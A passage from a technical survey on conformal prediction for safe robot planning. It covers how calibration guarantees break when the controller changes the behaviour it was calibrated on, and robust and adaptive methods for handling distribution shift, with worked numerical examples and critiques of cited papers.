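S-ATLAS can also try to avoid asking for help by having the robots choose again in a different order until every list has only one action. This worked in two of five examples, but it can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the list contains only the right action in 45 per cent of cases, only a wrong one in 5 per cent, and several actions including the right one in the other 50 per cent. A robot that asks for help in the unclear cases fails 5 per cent of the time. If each new order gave an independent result, a robot that kept reordering until one action remained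 would fail in 5 of every 50 decided cases, or 10 per cent. The calibration sequences did not go through this selection, so the rank argument does not cover reordering. The main tests of S-ATLAS did not use it. HERACLEs carries a similar risk when it replaces an unclear sub-task with another.

Neither planner has a rule for an empty list. Wang and colleagues state that the most probable action is always on the list, but this is false when every action falls below the threshold. KnowNo asks for help when the list is empty.

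### Looking further instead of asking

A robot can sometimes resolve its uncertainty by collecting more information. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that must answer a multiple-choice question about an unfamiliar building, such as whether the dishwasher is open. After every new camera image, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, gives a probability to each answer. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of possible answers, and the robot stops exploring when only one is left.

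The robot checks its answers at every stop, so it has many chances to discard the right one. The method therefore uses KnowNo's multi-step calibration. The vision-language model also marks directions that look worth exploring, and the robot stores them on a map because the model keeps no record of places it has seen.

Ren and colleagues tested the method in simulated scans of real buildings and on a Fetch mobile robot in rooms resembling homes and offices. They report that it performed better and more efficiently than baselines that explored without the model's guidance or did not calibrate its confidence. *EfficientEQA* (2024) addresses open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones. Its robot stops when one camera image stands out statistically from earlier ones as decisive for the answer.

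### Fewer questions and automatic formulas

Later work changes the language model as well as the calibration. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the LLM to shorten the calibrated lists, and reports shorter lists and fewer requests for help than its baselines. *KnowNo* had earlier reported that an early GPT-3 model overfitted when fine-tuned on the paper's multiple-choice tasks, even with thousands of examples. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities, so the engineer has to calibrate again. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the messages that language models exchange when they coordinate several agents.

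HERACLEs requires its user to supply a temporal-logic formula, but two other methods can translate ordinary instructions into one. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) does so with a conformal guarantee of correctness, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combines selective conformal prediction with a check of the translation's meaning. A robot that uses such a translator can mistranslate the instruction or fail to fulfil the formula. If each step succeeds with probability 95 per cent, the union bound guarantees only 90 per cent for the original instruction. Even that guarantee holds only if the planner's calibration missions resemble the formulas that the translator produces.

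## What if the controller changes the behaviour it was calibrated on?

The safety proof for the planners described earlier assumes that pedestrians do not react to the robot. Real pedestrians respond to how the robot drives. The calibrated limit on prediction error affects how the robot drives, so it also affects the errors it is supposed to bound.

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a pedestrian's path, and its predictor assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking. When the robot hangs back, pedestrians keep walking, and 95 per cent of the prediction errors are below 0.3 metres. With a margin of only 0.3 metres, the planner finds room just behind the pedestrian, and the robot drives straight for the gap. The pedestrian sees the robot coming and stops to let it pass, which leaves them 1.5 metres behind their predicted position, in the gap the robot is heading for.

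The engineer recalibrates on runs in which the robot drives through the gap and gets a limit of 1.5 metres. With that margin the gap is too narrow, so the robot waits. Pedestrians walk on again, the errors fall back to 0.3 metres, and the next calibration sends the robot through the gap again. Each limit is right for the controller that produced the data, but the robot always uses it with a different controller. Keeping the 1.5-metre limit would be enough for both controllers, but the robot would always wait.

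To end this cycle, the engineer needs a radius equal to the 95th percentile of the errors that result when the robot plans with it. No such radius exists in this example, because pedestrians switch abruptly between walking and stopping.

### Choosing a controller on the calibration data

Even when nobody reacts to the controller, the controller can also depend on the calibration data. Suppose a team simulates 20 controllers in the same 19 recorded scenes, computes a 95 per cent limit for each, and deploys the controller with the lowest limit. If all 20 are equally good and their scores are independent, the chosen limit is lowest only by chance, and on average it will hold in about 83 per cent of new scenes instead of 95. With 1,000 recorded scenes the figure would be 93.7 per cent, so more data reduce the error but do not remove it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues,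 2026) describes the same bias, in which choosing the policy that looks best favours estimates that understate the true risk.

The team can repair the guarantee by running the chosen controller in 19 new scenes and computing the limit again. The new scenes did not influence the choice, so the rank argument applies and average coverage returns to 95 per cent. Alternatively, the team can divide δ among the 20 controllers, which requires 399 scenes but makes the guarantee hold for whichever controller it picks. If people react to the robot, the chosen controller must drive among them in the new runs.

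Recalibrating on fresh data is enough only if the controller then stays the same. A planner that uses the limit as its safety margin changes with every recalibration, so it needs fresh data again.

### Predicting the reaction

One way to account for reactions to the robot is to use its states as an input to the prediction. *SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict a pedestrian's next movement from the past states of both the pedestrian and the car, and calibrates it on joint recordings of the two. A barrier function then keeps the car away from the calibrated region. The method assumes that the pedestrian's movement depends only on the current states.

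Joint recordings do not remove the circularity, because the calibration runs are exchangeable with a new run only if the car drives the same way in both. In the recordings, simulated cars drove at constant speeds between 0 and 15 metres per second. But the deployed car changes its speed to avoid the pedestrian, so it reaches combinations of position and speed that may be rare in the recordings.

The simulation, in which a pedestrian crossed a road as a car approached, was unlikely to expose this problem. The random part of the pedestrian's movement had the same distribution whatever the car did, so a network that had learned the average reaction would make similar errors with any controller. The following table shows how often the car and the pedestrian collided.

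| Controller | δ | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | – | 11.20% |
| Barrier function without a prediction region | – | 10.80% |
| SPARC | 0.50 | 4.21% |
| SPARC | 0.25 | 1.96% |
| SPARC | 0.15 | 1.62% |

With δ = 0.15, SPARC's collision rate was 1.62 per cent, compared with 11.20 per cent without a safety controller. The theorem limits collisions to 15 per cent of all trials, and SPARC's rate is far below that. Wang and colleagues instead divide SPARC's rate by the rate without a safety controller and take the result, 14.46 per cent, as confirmation of the limit. They used 100,000 calibration cases and state that they also ran 100,000 trials, but they equate the 11.20 per cent with 1,120 collisions, which would mean 10,000 trials.

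The regions were probably too small to meet their guarantee. The method defines a run's score as its largest error over all time steps. But for δ = 0.15, the reported limits are 0.75 along the road and 2.86 across it, almost exactly what the simulated noise gives for a single step. A limit for all 100 steps of a trial would be more than twice as large. Even for one step, 85 per cent coverage in each direction gives only about 72 per cent coverage in both together. Collisions were rare mainly because most errors do not put the pedestrian in front of the car.

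SPARC works without a constant describing how strongly people react, but it requires joint recordings made with the controller the car will use. An engineer can collect these only after choosing the controller.

### Changing the policy in small steps

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) accept that every new limit changes the policy and add a margin to cover the reaction to that change. In each round, their robot repeats the same kind of encounter many times with a fixed sequence of control inputs, then updates the sequence. Each round has four steps.

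1. Plan with a radius r around the predicted path, and carry out the plan n times among people.
2. Take the largest prediction error of each run as its score, and compute a limit q from the n scores. This limit is valid for the current plan.
3. Choose a new radius r′ that covers q plus the largest change in people's behaviour that the next plan could cause.
4. Compute the next plan with r′ and start again.

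The third step relies on the sensitivity assumption that if no control input changes by more than Δu, the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, ends up at most B·Δu from where they would otherwise have been. No prediction error can then grow by more than B·Δu, so a radius of q + B·Δu is large enough for the new plan.

However, Δu depends on the new plan, and the new plan depends on the radius. The engineer can search for a suitable radius by computing a plan for each candidate. A faster method assumes that the planner changes its inputs by at most L for every metre of change in the radius. With κ = B·L, the requirement becomes

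r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|.

The number κ is the most that people's paths can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. If q is below the current radius, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

For example, suppose the current radius r is 2 metres, the measured limit q is 0.8 metres and κ = 0.25. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. The radius has shrunk by 0.96 metres, so people's paths may shift by up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres. The new radius covers this shift, since 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. A radius of 0.8 metres would not allow for it. If q is above the current radius, the formula is r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ < 1.

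The proof of convergence assumes that a self-reproducing radius exists. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to that radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), so the proof requires κ < 1/3 to keep this factor below one. Sampling error keeps the radius from settling exactly, and with κ = 0.3 the remaining distance can be up to ten times the error in q.

Safety in each round depends on a valid κ, a safe starting radius and a planner that finds a solution, not on convergence. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a radius large enough for any permitted policy, but such a radius may block every path. The guarantee is calibration-conditional and applies to each round separately. At 95 per cent confidence per round, the union bound gives no assurance that 20 rounds are all safe.

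### Can the sensitivity be measured?

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for B from the Lipschitz constants of the robot's and the pedestrian's motion, but they warn that B grows very quickly with the length of the run. For their simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a B of about 190 over 50 steps, or 5 seconds, if the car never comes closer than 0.8 metres. A change of 0.1 metres per second in the car's speed could then move the pedestrian by 19 metres, although this pedestrian covers at most about 7.5 metres in that time. κ would also be far above one, so the method could not start.

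They therefore suggest estimating the constants from data by comparing the plans and the pedestrian's paths for several radii and taking the steepest change. In a simulator, the engineer can replay the same pedestrian with the same random numbers against two plans. On a street, nobody can observe the same person with the same intentions twice. An engineer could instead compare the error quantiles of two groups of pedestrians, but would have to test some of the plans on people before having a guarantee for those plans. The abrupt pedestrian in the delivery robot example has no finite B, because a tiny increase in the robot's speed can move the pedestrian by 1.5 metres.

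In the simulation, the car repelled the pedestrian but not the reverse, and the predictor ignored this effect. With 1,000 calibration runs per round and a coverage target of 90 per cent, the method's radius shrank and settled near 0.78, while coverage stayed at the target. Recalibrating without the extra margin gave regions that missed the pedestrian's path in nearly all runs during the early rounds, though coverage recovered once the radius settled. Calibrating only once, on pedestrians who did not react to the car, gave a radius of about 0.54, and the regions missed the path in nearly all runs in every round.

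A simulation of a quadcopter flying among five others was a weaker test. It used 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs per round. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and to about 1 metre after five, and coverage stayed above the 90 per cent target. But the baselines had no collisions either, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and their behaviour hardly changed. The experiment also used κ = 0.6, which is too large for the convergence proof. The radius probably settled anyway because it was mostly shrinking, and the factor for a shrinking radius is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 here.

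### When the machine's own model is wrong

The same problem can arise when no people are involved, as in the earlier chair detector example. A controller with a barrier function uses a model of the machine to predict how its actions will change the barrier value. If the model's error is at most r, the controller can use a correspondingly larger safety margin. An engineer can calibrate r on recorded runs, but the new margin may lead the controller to states where the model is less accurate.

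*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the added margin makes a safe system unsafe. A machine starts at a position x between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. According to the model, a positive input increases x, but in reality it decreases x. The original controller applies a constant input of −0.3, so x grows and every run is safe. Because the model is so wrong, calibration at 90 per cent gives a margin of 1.34. To satisfy the barrier condition with this margin, the new controller applies a strong positive input, which the model predicts will move the machine away from 0. Instead, in every run the machine goes below 0 within two seconds and the model error exceeds 1.34.

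The remedy is the same sequence of small updates, with the margin in place of the radius. This also works for Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so a controller that keeps reducing this number brings the machine to the target.

The engineer again needs κ, here the most the model error can change per unit change in the margin. The theory assumes that the machine stays in a bounded region for every permitted margin and that its true equations of motion are Lipschitz there. The value the formula gives for κ grows exponentially with the length of the run. Estimating κ from data is more realistic here than with pedestrians, because the only randomness in this theory is in the starting state, so an engineer can start the machine twice from the same state and compare two controllers. The starting margin does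 not have to be safe, so the first round may fail and should be run in a simulator or a test hall.

All the experiments were simulations with a 90 per cent target. The first test was an inverted pendulum, with 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs per round. The controller with the updated margin stabilised the pendulum, and the one without a margin did not. A margin calibrated once also worked well. The second test was a maze with 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs per round, and κ = 0.3.

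| Margin in the maze | Runs with model error within the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated without allowance for the change | 87.2% | 100% |
| Iterative method | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the iterative method met the target for the model error, but the machine never hit an obstacle with any of the three methods. The iterative method's 99.8 per cent coverage is largely due to a cautious concentration inequality. For 95 per cent confidence, the inequality sets the margin at the 198th smallest of 200 scores, which on average covers 98.5 per cent of new runs with the same controller. The other two margins use the same rank, so their lower coverage shows how much changing the controller matters.

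### Mixing a new policy with a safe one

Prinster and colleagues start from a safe policy whose risk is known to be acceptable, and use its recorded data to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. They don't need a constant for how strongly the world reacts to the controller. Both policies must choose their actions at random with known probabilities. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to one. The result is the safe policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is very large.

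Suppose a car at a junction can go or wait. It goes in 10 per cent of cases under the safe policy and 90 per cent under the new one. One time in five, going leads to a violation, such as forcing another driver to brake, while waiting never does. The risk is then 2 per cent under the safe policy and 18 per cent under the new one. With β = 1, the capped probabilities of going and waiting are both 0.1. After rescaling, the car goes half the time, and the risk is 10 per cent.

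The engineer can estimate this risk without running the mixed policy. In 1,000 decisions, the safe policy might go 100 times and cause 20 violations. The mixed policy goes five times as often, so each recorded "go" counts five times and each "wait" counts five ninths. The weighted total is 100 violations in 1,000 decisions, or a risk of 10 per cent. The algorithm increases β from a small value and stops before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the worst outcome of the next action, exceeds the permitted risk. With a limit of 10 per cent, it would stop slightly below β = 1.

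The theorem covers the choice of β, so the engineer does not need new data after choosing it. It limits the expected loss over situations and calibration data. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the permitted risk α is at most one half, the bound is α + (1 − α)ε, where ε measures the relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced. If α is 0.10 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 14.5 per cent. The theorem also requires exact weights, but computing them takes too long, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

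An engineer can measure the safe policy's risk from past operation. The action probabilities are available for many learned policies, but an MPC planner always chooses the same action in the same situation. If the safe planner never went at the junction, its data would not show what happens when the car goes. The method also assumes that each situation arises equally often under both policies, and that people respond to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The second assumption may fail if drivers learn over several months that the car usually waits.

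None of the main experiments involved a robot in operation. In one, an algorithm chose which records to add to a prediction model's training data, using three data sets, one of them on robot arm kinematics. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the permitted 20 per cent while the prediction error fell. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates protein design. Without the method, more than 80 per cent of its proposals were soon infeasible. When the method allowed somewhat more than 60 per cent to be infeasible, the search found slightly better sequences than it did without a limit, probably because it wasted fewer trials. That rate is acceptable for failed proposals in a computer but not for collisions. A third experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related method that sets a threshold for removing doubtful claims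 rather than a policy.

### Predicting the outcome of an untried policy

Off-policy prediction uses recordings from an old policy to predict what would happen under a new one. Its conformal versions give a region that contains the new outcome with a chosen probability, so an engineer can check a controller before using it on the road. A common approach gives more weight to recorded runs that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one.

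This approach does not need a model of how pedestrians react. If they respond to the robot's actions in the same way under both policies, their part of a run's probability cancels out of the weight. Only the robot's action probabilities remain, and these can be known exactly. But the weights become very uneven in long runs, because the ratios for the individual steps multiply. If the new policy makes each of 50 actions 10 per cent more likely, the run's weight is about 117. A few runs can then dominate the calibration set, and the resulting region may be very large or infinite.

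*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) introduces MA-COPP, which predicts the complete paths of all agents when one or more of them change policy. Earlier methods predicted only a single number, such as the reward, for one agent. The multi-agent problem is harder because a change in one agent's policy also affects the paths of the others. In tests on PettingZoo, a library of simulated multi-agent tasks, and the F1TENTH autonomous racing environment, MA-COPP reached its target coverage under several kinds of policy change.

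## What can be guaranteed when the shift has a known limit?

Calibration data can also differ from deployment data for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as the move from a simulator to a street. Any such difference in distribution is called a distribution shift, and it can occur even when new data are carefully collected by the same procedure. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a team that rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedure. Accuracies on the new test sets were 3 to 15 per cent lower than published for CIFAR-10 and more than 11 per cent lower for ImageNet.

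Robust conformal prediction needs no data from deployment. Instead, the engineer supplies a number ε that limits the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, and uses a higher calibration score as the limit C than standard conformal prediction would.

### Taking a higher score

The simplest distance for this purpose is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is 0.02, an event with 97 per cent probability under the first has at least 95 per cent probability under the second.

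The relevant event is that the new score R₀ stays within C. For any fixed C,

P_deployment(R₀ ≤ C) ≥ P_calibration(R₀ ≤ C) − ε.

To get 1 − δ on the left, the engineer needs 1 − δ + ε on the right. Split conformal prediction provides this if C is the calibration score in position

p = ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉,

which is the quantile of the K scores at level (1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε). The first inequality holds for every C, so it still holds on average over calibration sets, provided the new run is independent of them.

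With δ = 0.05 and K = 1,000, the ordinary limit is the 951st smallest score. Allowing for a shift of up to ε = 0.02 raises it to the 971st, so the limit increases by the gap between those two scores.

A finite limit now requires K ≥ (1 − δ + ε)/(δ − ε). At δ = 0.05, the minimum is 33 runs for ε = 0.02, 99 for ε = 0.04 and 999 for ε = 0.049. Once ε reaches δ, no number of runs is enough. If ε is larger than δ, more than 5 per cent of deployment runs could exceed any finite limit. If ε equals δ, C would have to hold with certainty under the calibration distribution, which no finite sample can establish.

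### What the choice of distance assumes

Cauchois and colleagues work with a whole family of distances, the f-divergences, which average some function f of the ratio between the two probability densities. For each of them, the worst case depends only on a function g(β), the lowest possible coverage in deployment when coverage under the calibration distribution is β. For total variation, g(β) = β − ε. (Their theorem excludes this case for technical reasons, but the direct argument above covers it.) For a chi-squared divergence of at most D,

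g(β) = β − √(2Dβ(1−β)).

The two distances can lead to very different results for the same shift. Suppose half of all situations disappear in deployment and the other half become twice as common. The total variation distance is 0.5, so at δ = 0.05 there is no finite limit. The chi-squared divergence is also 0.5, but g(β) = 0.95 has the solution β = 0.9977, so 438 calibration runs are enough.

The difference arises because total variation allows deployment to include situations that never occur under the calibration distribution, as long as they are rare. A finite chi-squared divergence rules these out and limits how much more common a rare situation can become. An engineer who chooses chi-squared divergence therefore assumes that the simulator could have produced any situation found on the street.

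### Shifts that move every score a little

Total variation is a poor measure of small systematic errors. If prediction errors lie between 10 and 11 centimetres in the simulator and between 12 and 13 in reality, the total variation distance is 1, the highest possible value. Yet adding 3 centimetres to the error limit would more than cover the change.

Wasserstein distances measure how far the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The strictest version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, is at most s if the simulated and real scores can be paired so that no pair differs by more than s. The engineer then adds s to C. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines this with total variation. It allows a share ε of the runs to change arbitrarily and the other scores to move by at most s. Then

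P(R₀ > C + s) ≤ P_calibration(R > C) + ε,

because a new score above C + s either belongs to the arbitrary share or has a partner above C. If C is the score in position ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉, the right-hand side is at most δ on average over calibration sets. With the earlier numbers and s = 3 centimetres, the limit is the 971st score plus 3 centimetres. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, state a slightly more cautious form of this result, which they take from Aolaritei and others.

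### Shifts in the inputs alone

Sometimes the engineer knows how the mix of situations will change. Suppose 4 per cent of the calibration runs took place in fog, but 40 per cent of the robot's runs in a harbour will. The total variation distance is 0.36, far too large for a robust limit at δ = 0.05. Weighted conformal prediction can handle this shift if fog causes the same errors in the harbour as it did during calibration.

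Cauchois and colleagues credit the method to Tibshirani and others, who published it in 2019. Each input u gets the weight

w(u) = (density of u in deployment) / (density of u in calibration).

The limit is the smallest value c for which the calibration runs with scores up to c carry enough weight:

Σ (over runs i with R_i ≤ c) w(u_i) ≥ (1 − δ) × [w(u₀) + Σ (over all K runs) w(u_j)],

where u₀ is the new input. The weights change how much probability each score carries and leave the scores themselves alone. If all weights are 1, the formula gives the ordinary limit.

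In the harbour example, a foggy run has the weight 0.40/0.04 = 10 and a clear one 0.60/0.96 = 0.625. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration runs and the 40 foggy ones have the 40 largest errors. The ordinary limit, the 951st smallest score, is below all 40 foggy scores, so it would hold in only about 59 per cent of runs in the harbour. With weighting, the total weight is 1,010, including 10 for a new foggy run, and at most 5 per cent of it, or 50.5, may lie above the limit. The new run takes up 10 of this, which leaves room for four foggy scores, so the limit is the fifth largest score. Coverage in the harbour is then about 95 per cent.

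Readers who know the method from the survey by Lindemann and colleagues may want to check the formula, because the survey inverts the ratio and multiplies the scores by the weights. In this example, a foggy run would get a weight of 0.1, which would shrink its large error when that error matters most.

Weighting needs inputs from deployment but no scores, so an engineer can use camera images without knowing the true positions of the objects in them. But the ratio of two densities is hard to estimate for images or other inputs with many dimensions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that control methods based on weighting have to estimate this ratio in practice, and that coverage can fall as a result. Weighting also fails for inputs that never occurred in calibration, and it doesn't correct most differences between a simulator and reality. If the simulator has the wrong tyre friction, the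 same starting state leads to a different error, and reweighting the starting states doesn't fix that.

### Monitoring and reachable sets under shift

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues apply the total variation limit to failure prediction in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. The monitors described earlier subtract a calibrated limit from a forecast robustness value, either directly or through its separate conditions. Here the calibrated limit is a higher quantile of the calibration scores. The indirect method also uses a single normalised score for all time steps instead of a union bound, which would require ε to be below δ divided by the number of steps.

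The first test used the altitude of a simulated F-16. The random noise at each time step had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. The second test used a simulated Franka robot arm, which had to show a small box to a human inspector, move slowly near that person and put the box down at a target. The box's starting area moved by 1 centimetre in each of two directions between calibration and testing. The target coverage was 80 per cent in both tests. Each experiment ran 50 times, with 100 test runs for the aircraft and 200 for the arm. The positions in the table follow from the formula above.

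| Test | Calibration runs | ε | Position without correction | Position with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, both methods | 2,000 | 0.142 | 1,601 | 1,885 |
| Robot arm, direct method | 1,500 | 0.051 | 1,201 | 1,278 |
| Robot arm, indirect method | 1,500 | 0.076 | 1,201 | 1,315 |

The coverage figures appear only in histograms. For the F-16, the direct method needed the correction to reach the target, while the indirect method reached it either way because it was already more conservative than necessary. For the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues report coverage above 80 per cent with the corrected indirect method. A follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), extends the approach to requirements about space as well as time. In its example, only the robust algorithm reached the 80 per cent target.

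The F-16 test also shows why engineers should measure the shift on the scores. The distance between two score distributions is never larger than the distance between the distributions of runs that produced them, and it can be much smaller. The total variation distance between whole runs of 106 noisy altitude readings was about 0.74, which would rule out any finite limit at δ = 0.2, but the distance between the scores was only about 0.14. However, a score depends on the requirement and the predictor, so the engineer has to measure the distance again when either changes.

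The reachability method of Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh uses the same correction for differences between a simulator and the real machine. The engineer computes the surrogate model's reachable set as before, then enlarges it by the higher score. In the earlier example of two cars, if this correction raised the error limit from 0.4 to 0.6 metres, the smallest possible gap would fall from 1.6 to 1.4 metres, still above the required 1 metre. If the error limit rose above 1.0 metres, the engineer could no longer verify the requirement, even if the real cars were safe.

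### Generating calibration data for new conditions

A large shift makes a robust limit useless, so Rahaman and colleagues first try to reduce the shift. They assume the robot can observe a quantity that describes current conditions, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model trained on data from several conditions generates synthetic prediction errors for the observed condition, and the planner calibrates on them. The robust margin then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones.

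In their simulation, a vehicle had to pass two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The original calibration data came from one setting. In ten test settings, the obstacles headed for different points across the corridor, none of which occurred in the original data. The model trained on five of these settings, and the other five were new to it. The vehicle recognised the setting from the obstacles' average sideways speed. The target coverage was 90 per cent, and the paper compares four ways to set the limit:

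- With the original calibration data, as in the planner of Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, the vehicle often violated the safety distance when it planned only once.
- With synthetic errors and no robust margin, violations still occurred.
- With a margin estimated from test data, coverage reached the target in all ten settings and safety was nearly perfect.
- With a margin computed from a formula for the diffusion model's error, the results were similar.

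Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor. The results appear only in plots, so the exact coverage in each setting is unclear.

The last of these margins lacks the guarantee the paper claims. The formula limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on the average squared movement of the scores, but the planner treats this as a limit on the movement of every score. A 2-Wasserstein distance of 0.1 allows a quarter of the scores to rise by 0.2, and adding 0.1 to the limit would not cover them. To ensure that at most 2 per cent of scores move further than the margin, the planner would have to add 0.71, and also raise the position to allow for those 2 per cent. The formula also applies to single errors, whereas the planner's score is the largest of many errors in a run and depends on how those errors occur together.

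Computation time may be another obstacle. Solving the planning problem took about 42 milliseconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples brought the total to somewhat less than half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation's time step was an eighth of a second, so the computation would fall several steps behind. They leave shifts caused by the robot's own behaviour, the subject of the previous section, to future work.

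### Where does ε come from?

Every robust guarantee in this section depends on ε, the limit on the shift, which cannot be determined from the calibration scores alone. Rahaman and colleagues say that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. Like Zhao and colleagues, they suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter, as engineers do with safety margins in robust control.

If the engineer assumes a value for ε, coverage of at least 95 per cent is guaranteed only if the true shift is no larger than ε. If the shift is measured by total variation and exceeds ε, coverage falls below 95 per cent by at most the excess. For example, if the engineer assumes a distance of 0.02 and the true distance is 0.05, coverage is still at least 92 per cent. Cauchois and colleagues prove a similar result for the other divergences.

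Instead of guessing the size of the shift, the engineer can work backwards to find the largest shift under which the controller would still pass its test. Suppose it passes if the limit is below zero, and 990 of 1,000 calibration scores are negative. At δ = 0.05, the controller still passes for a total variation distance of up to 990/1,001 − 0.95, or about 0.039. The calibration data determine this figure, but someone still has to judge whether the real shift is smaller.

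Occasionally the cause of a shift is known well enough to calculate ε. In the robot arm test, the two starting areas were squares with 20-centimetre sides, offset by 1 centimetre in each direction. They share about 90 per cent of their area, so the distance between the two distributions of starting positions is 0.0975. If nothing else changed, the distribution of any score could not shift by more than that. The experiment discarded failed attempts to grasp the box, which could alter the figure slightly. Differences between a simulator and a real street are rarely this simple to describe.

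Zhao and colleagues instead estimated ε from deployment data. They took 800 runs from each distribution, fitted smooth curves to the two sets of scores and measured the area between the curves. Such an estimate is noisy. Sorting 800 scores from each of two identical distributions into eight equally likely bins gives a measured distance of about 0.05 on average, although the true distance is zero. Their estimate for the direct method on the robot arm was 0.051. Smoothing can also hide a real difference, such as a small group of runs with very large errors.

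A valid guarantee would have to allow for this sampling error. With 800 deployment runs, a standard inequality for empirical distributions gives the probability that the score stays below any chosen limit to within about 4 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. At δ = 0.05, this margin of error takes up nearly the whole failure probability before any real shift is counted. The experiments in this section allowed failure probabilities of 10 or 20 per cent, so the same margin would take up a smaller share.

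An engineer with 800 scored runs from deployment doesn't need ε, because 19 such runs are enough to calibrate directly at 95 per cent. Zhao and colleagues say they estimated the shift only to validate their algorithms. An estimate is more useful for a condition without any data, and Rahaman and colleagues make one by combining test data from the most similar known conditions. The guarantee then depends on the new condition resembling those conditions, which the data cannot confirm.

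Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to choose ε from the calibration data alone. Their algorithm searches for groups of similar inputs, each above a minimum size, in which the ordinary limit fails most often. It then makes ε large enough to restore coverage in these groups, because future data may contain more of the cases that are already difficult, such as the foggy runs in the harbour. Cauchois and colleagues call this approach well motivated but heuristic. It can prepare a robot for more fog only if some of the simulated calibration runs were foggy.

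## What can be guaranteed when the shift has no known limit?

A robust limit holds only if someone can say in advance how large the shift will be. Even when nobody can, a robot can check its prediction of where a pedestrian will be against where it sees them a moment later. Adaptive conformal prediction uses these checks to widen the prediction regions after misses and narrow them after hits. This guarantees the share of misses over a long period, whatever caused the errors and even if people react to the robot, but it guarantees nothing about any particular step.

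### Steering the miss rate

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed failure probability δ with a level δ(t) that changes at every step. The region at step t comes from past scores, as in split conformal prediction, but with δ(t) in place of δ. After the robot has seen the outcome, it updates the level:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t)),

where e(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.0475 and a hit raises it by 0.0025. One miss therefore cancels 19 hits, which is the ratio of hits to misses at a miss rate of 5 per cent.

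The region contains every outcome when the level is below zero and is empty when the level is above one. Once the level is negative, no miss can occur, so the next change is upwards. Since each change is smaller than γ, the level never falls below −γ, and by the same argument it never rises above 1 + γ.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the first T updates. All the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

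δ(T+1) − δ(1) = γ(Tδ − number of misses),

and after rearranging

(number of misses)/T − δ = (δ(1) − δ(T+1)) / (γT).

The numerator is bounded, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. With γ = 0.05, a starting level of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the miss rate can fall below its target by at most (0.95 + 0.05)/50 = 0.02 and exceed it by at most (0.05 + 0.05)/50 = 0.002, so it lies between 3 and 5.2 per cent. The proof uses no probability, and the result holds even if an adversary chooses the errors.

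A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the regions vary more in size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of share prices with 90 per cent coverage. At that step size, the bound after 1,000 steps still allows a miss rate 2 points above the 10 per cent target. Its lower limit is 18 points below the target, which is less than zero and so rules nothing out. They examined 12 stocks and showed four for which a fixed level clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the fixed level's coverage fell during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90 per cent over two-year periods.

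### What a robot can do with an infinite region

Suppose a robot starts at a level of 0.05, again with γ = 0.05, and a pedestrian's sudden change of pace causes two misses in a row. The level drops to 0.0025 and then to −0.045, so the region becomes infinite. Bringing the level back to zero takes 0.045/0.0025 = 18 covered steps. At eight predictions per second, that is more than two seconds in which no plan is admissible, because the region includes every possible position of the pedestrian. All 18 steps count as covered, although the predictions may be no better than before.

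*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the infinite region with a very large one. An obstacle can accelerate only so much in one time step, which physically limits the prediction error. If that limit is right, a region of this size is still certain to contain the obstacle's actual position.

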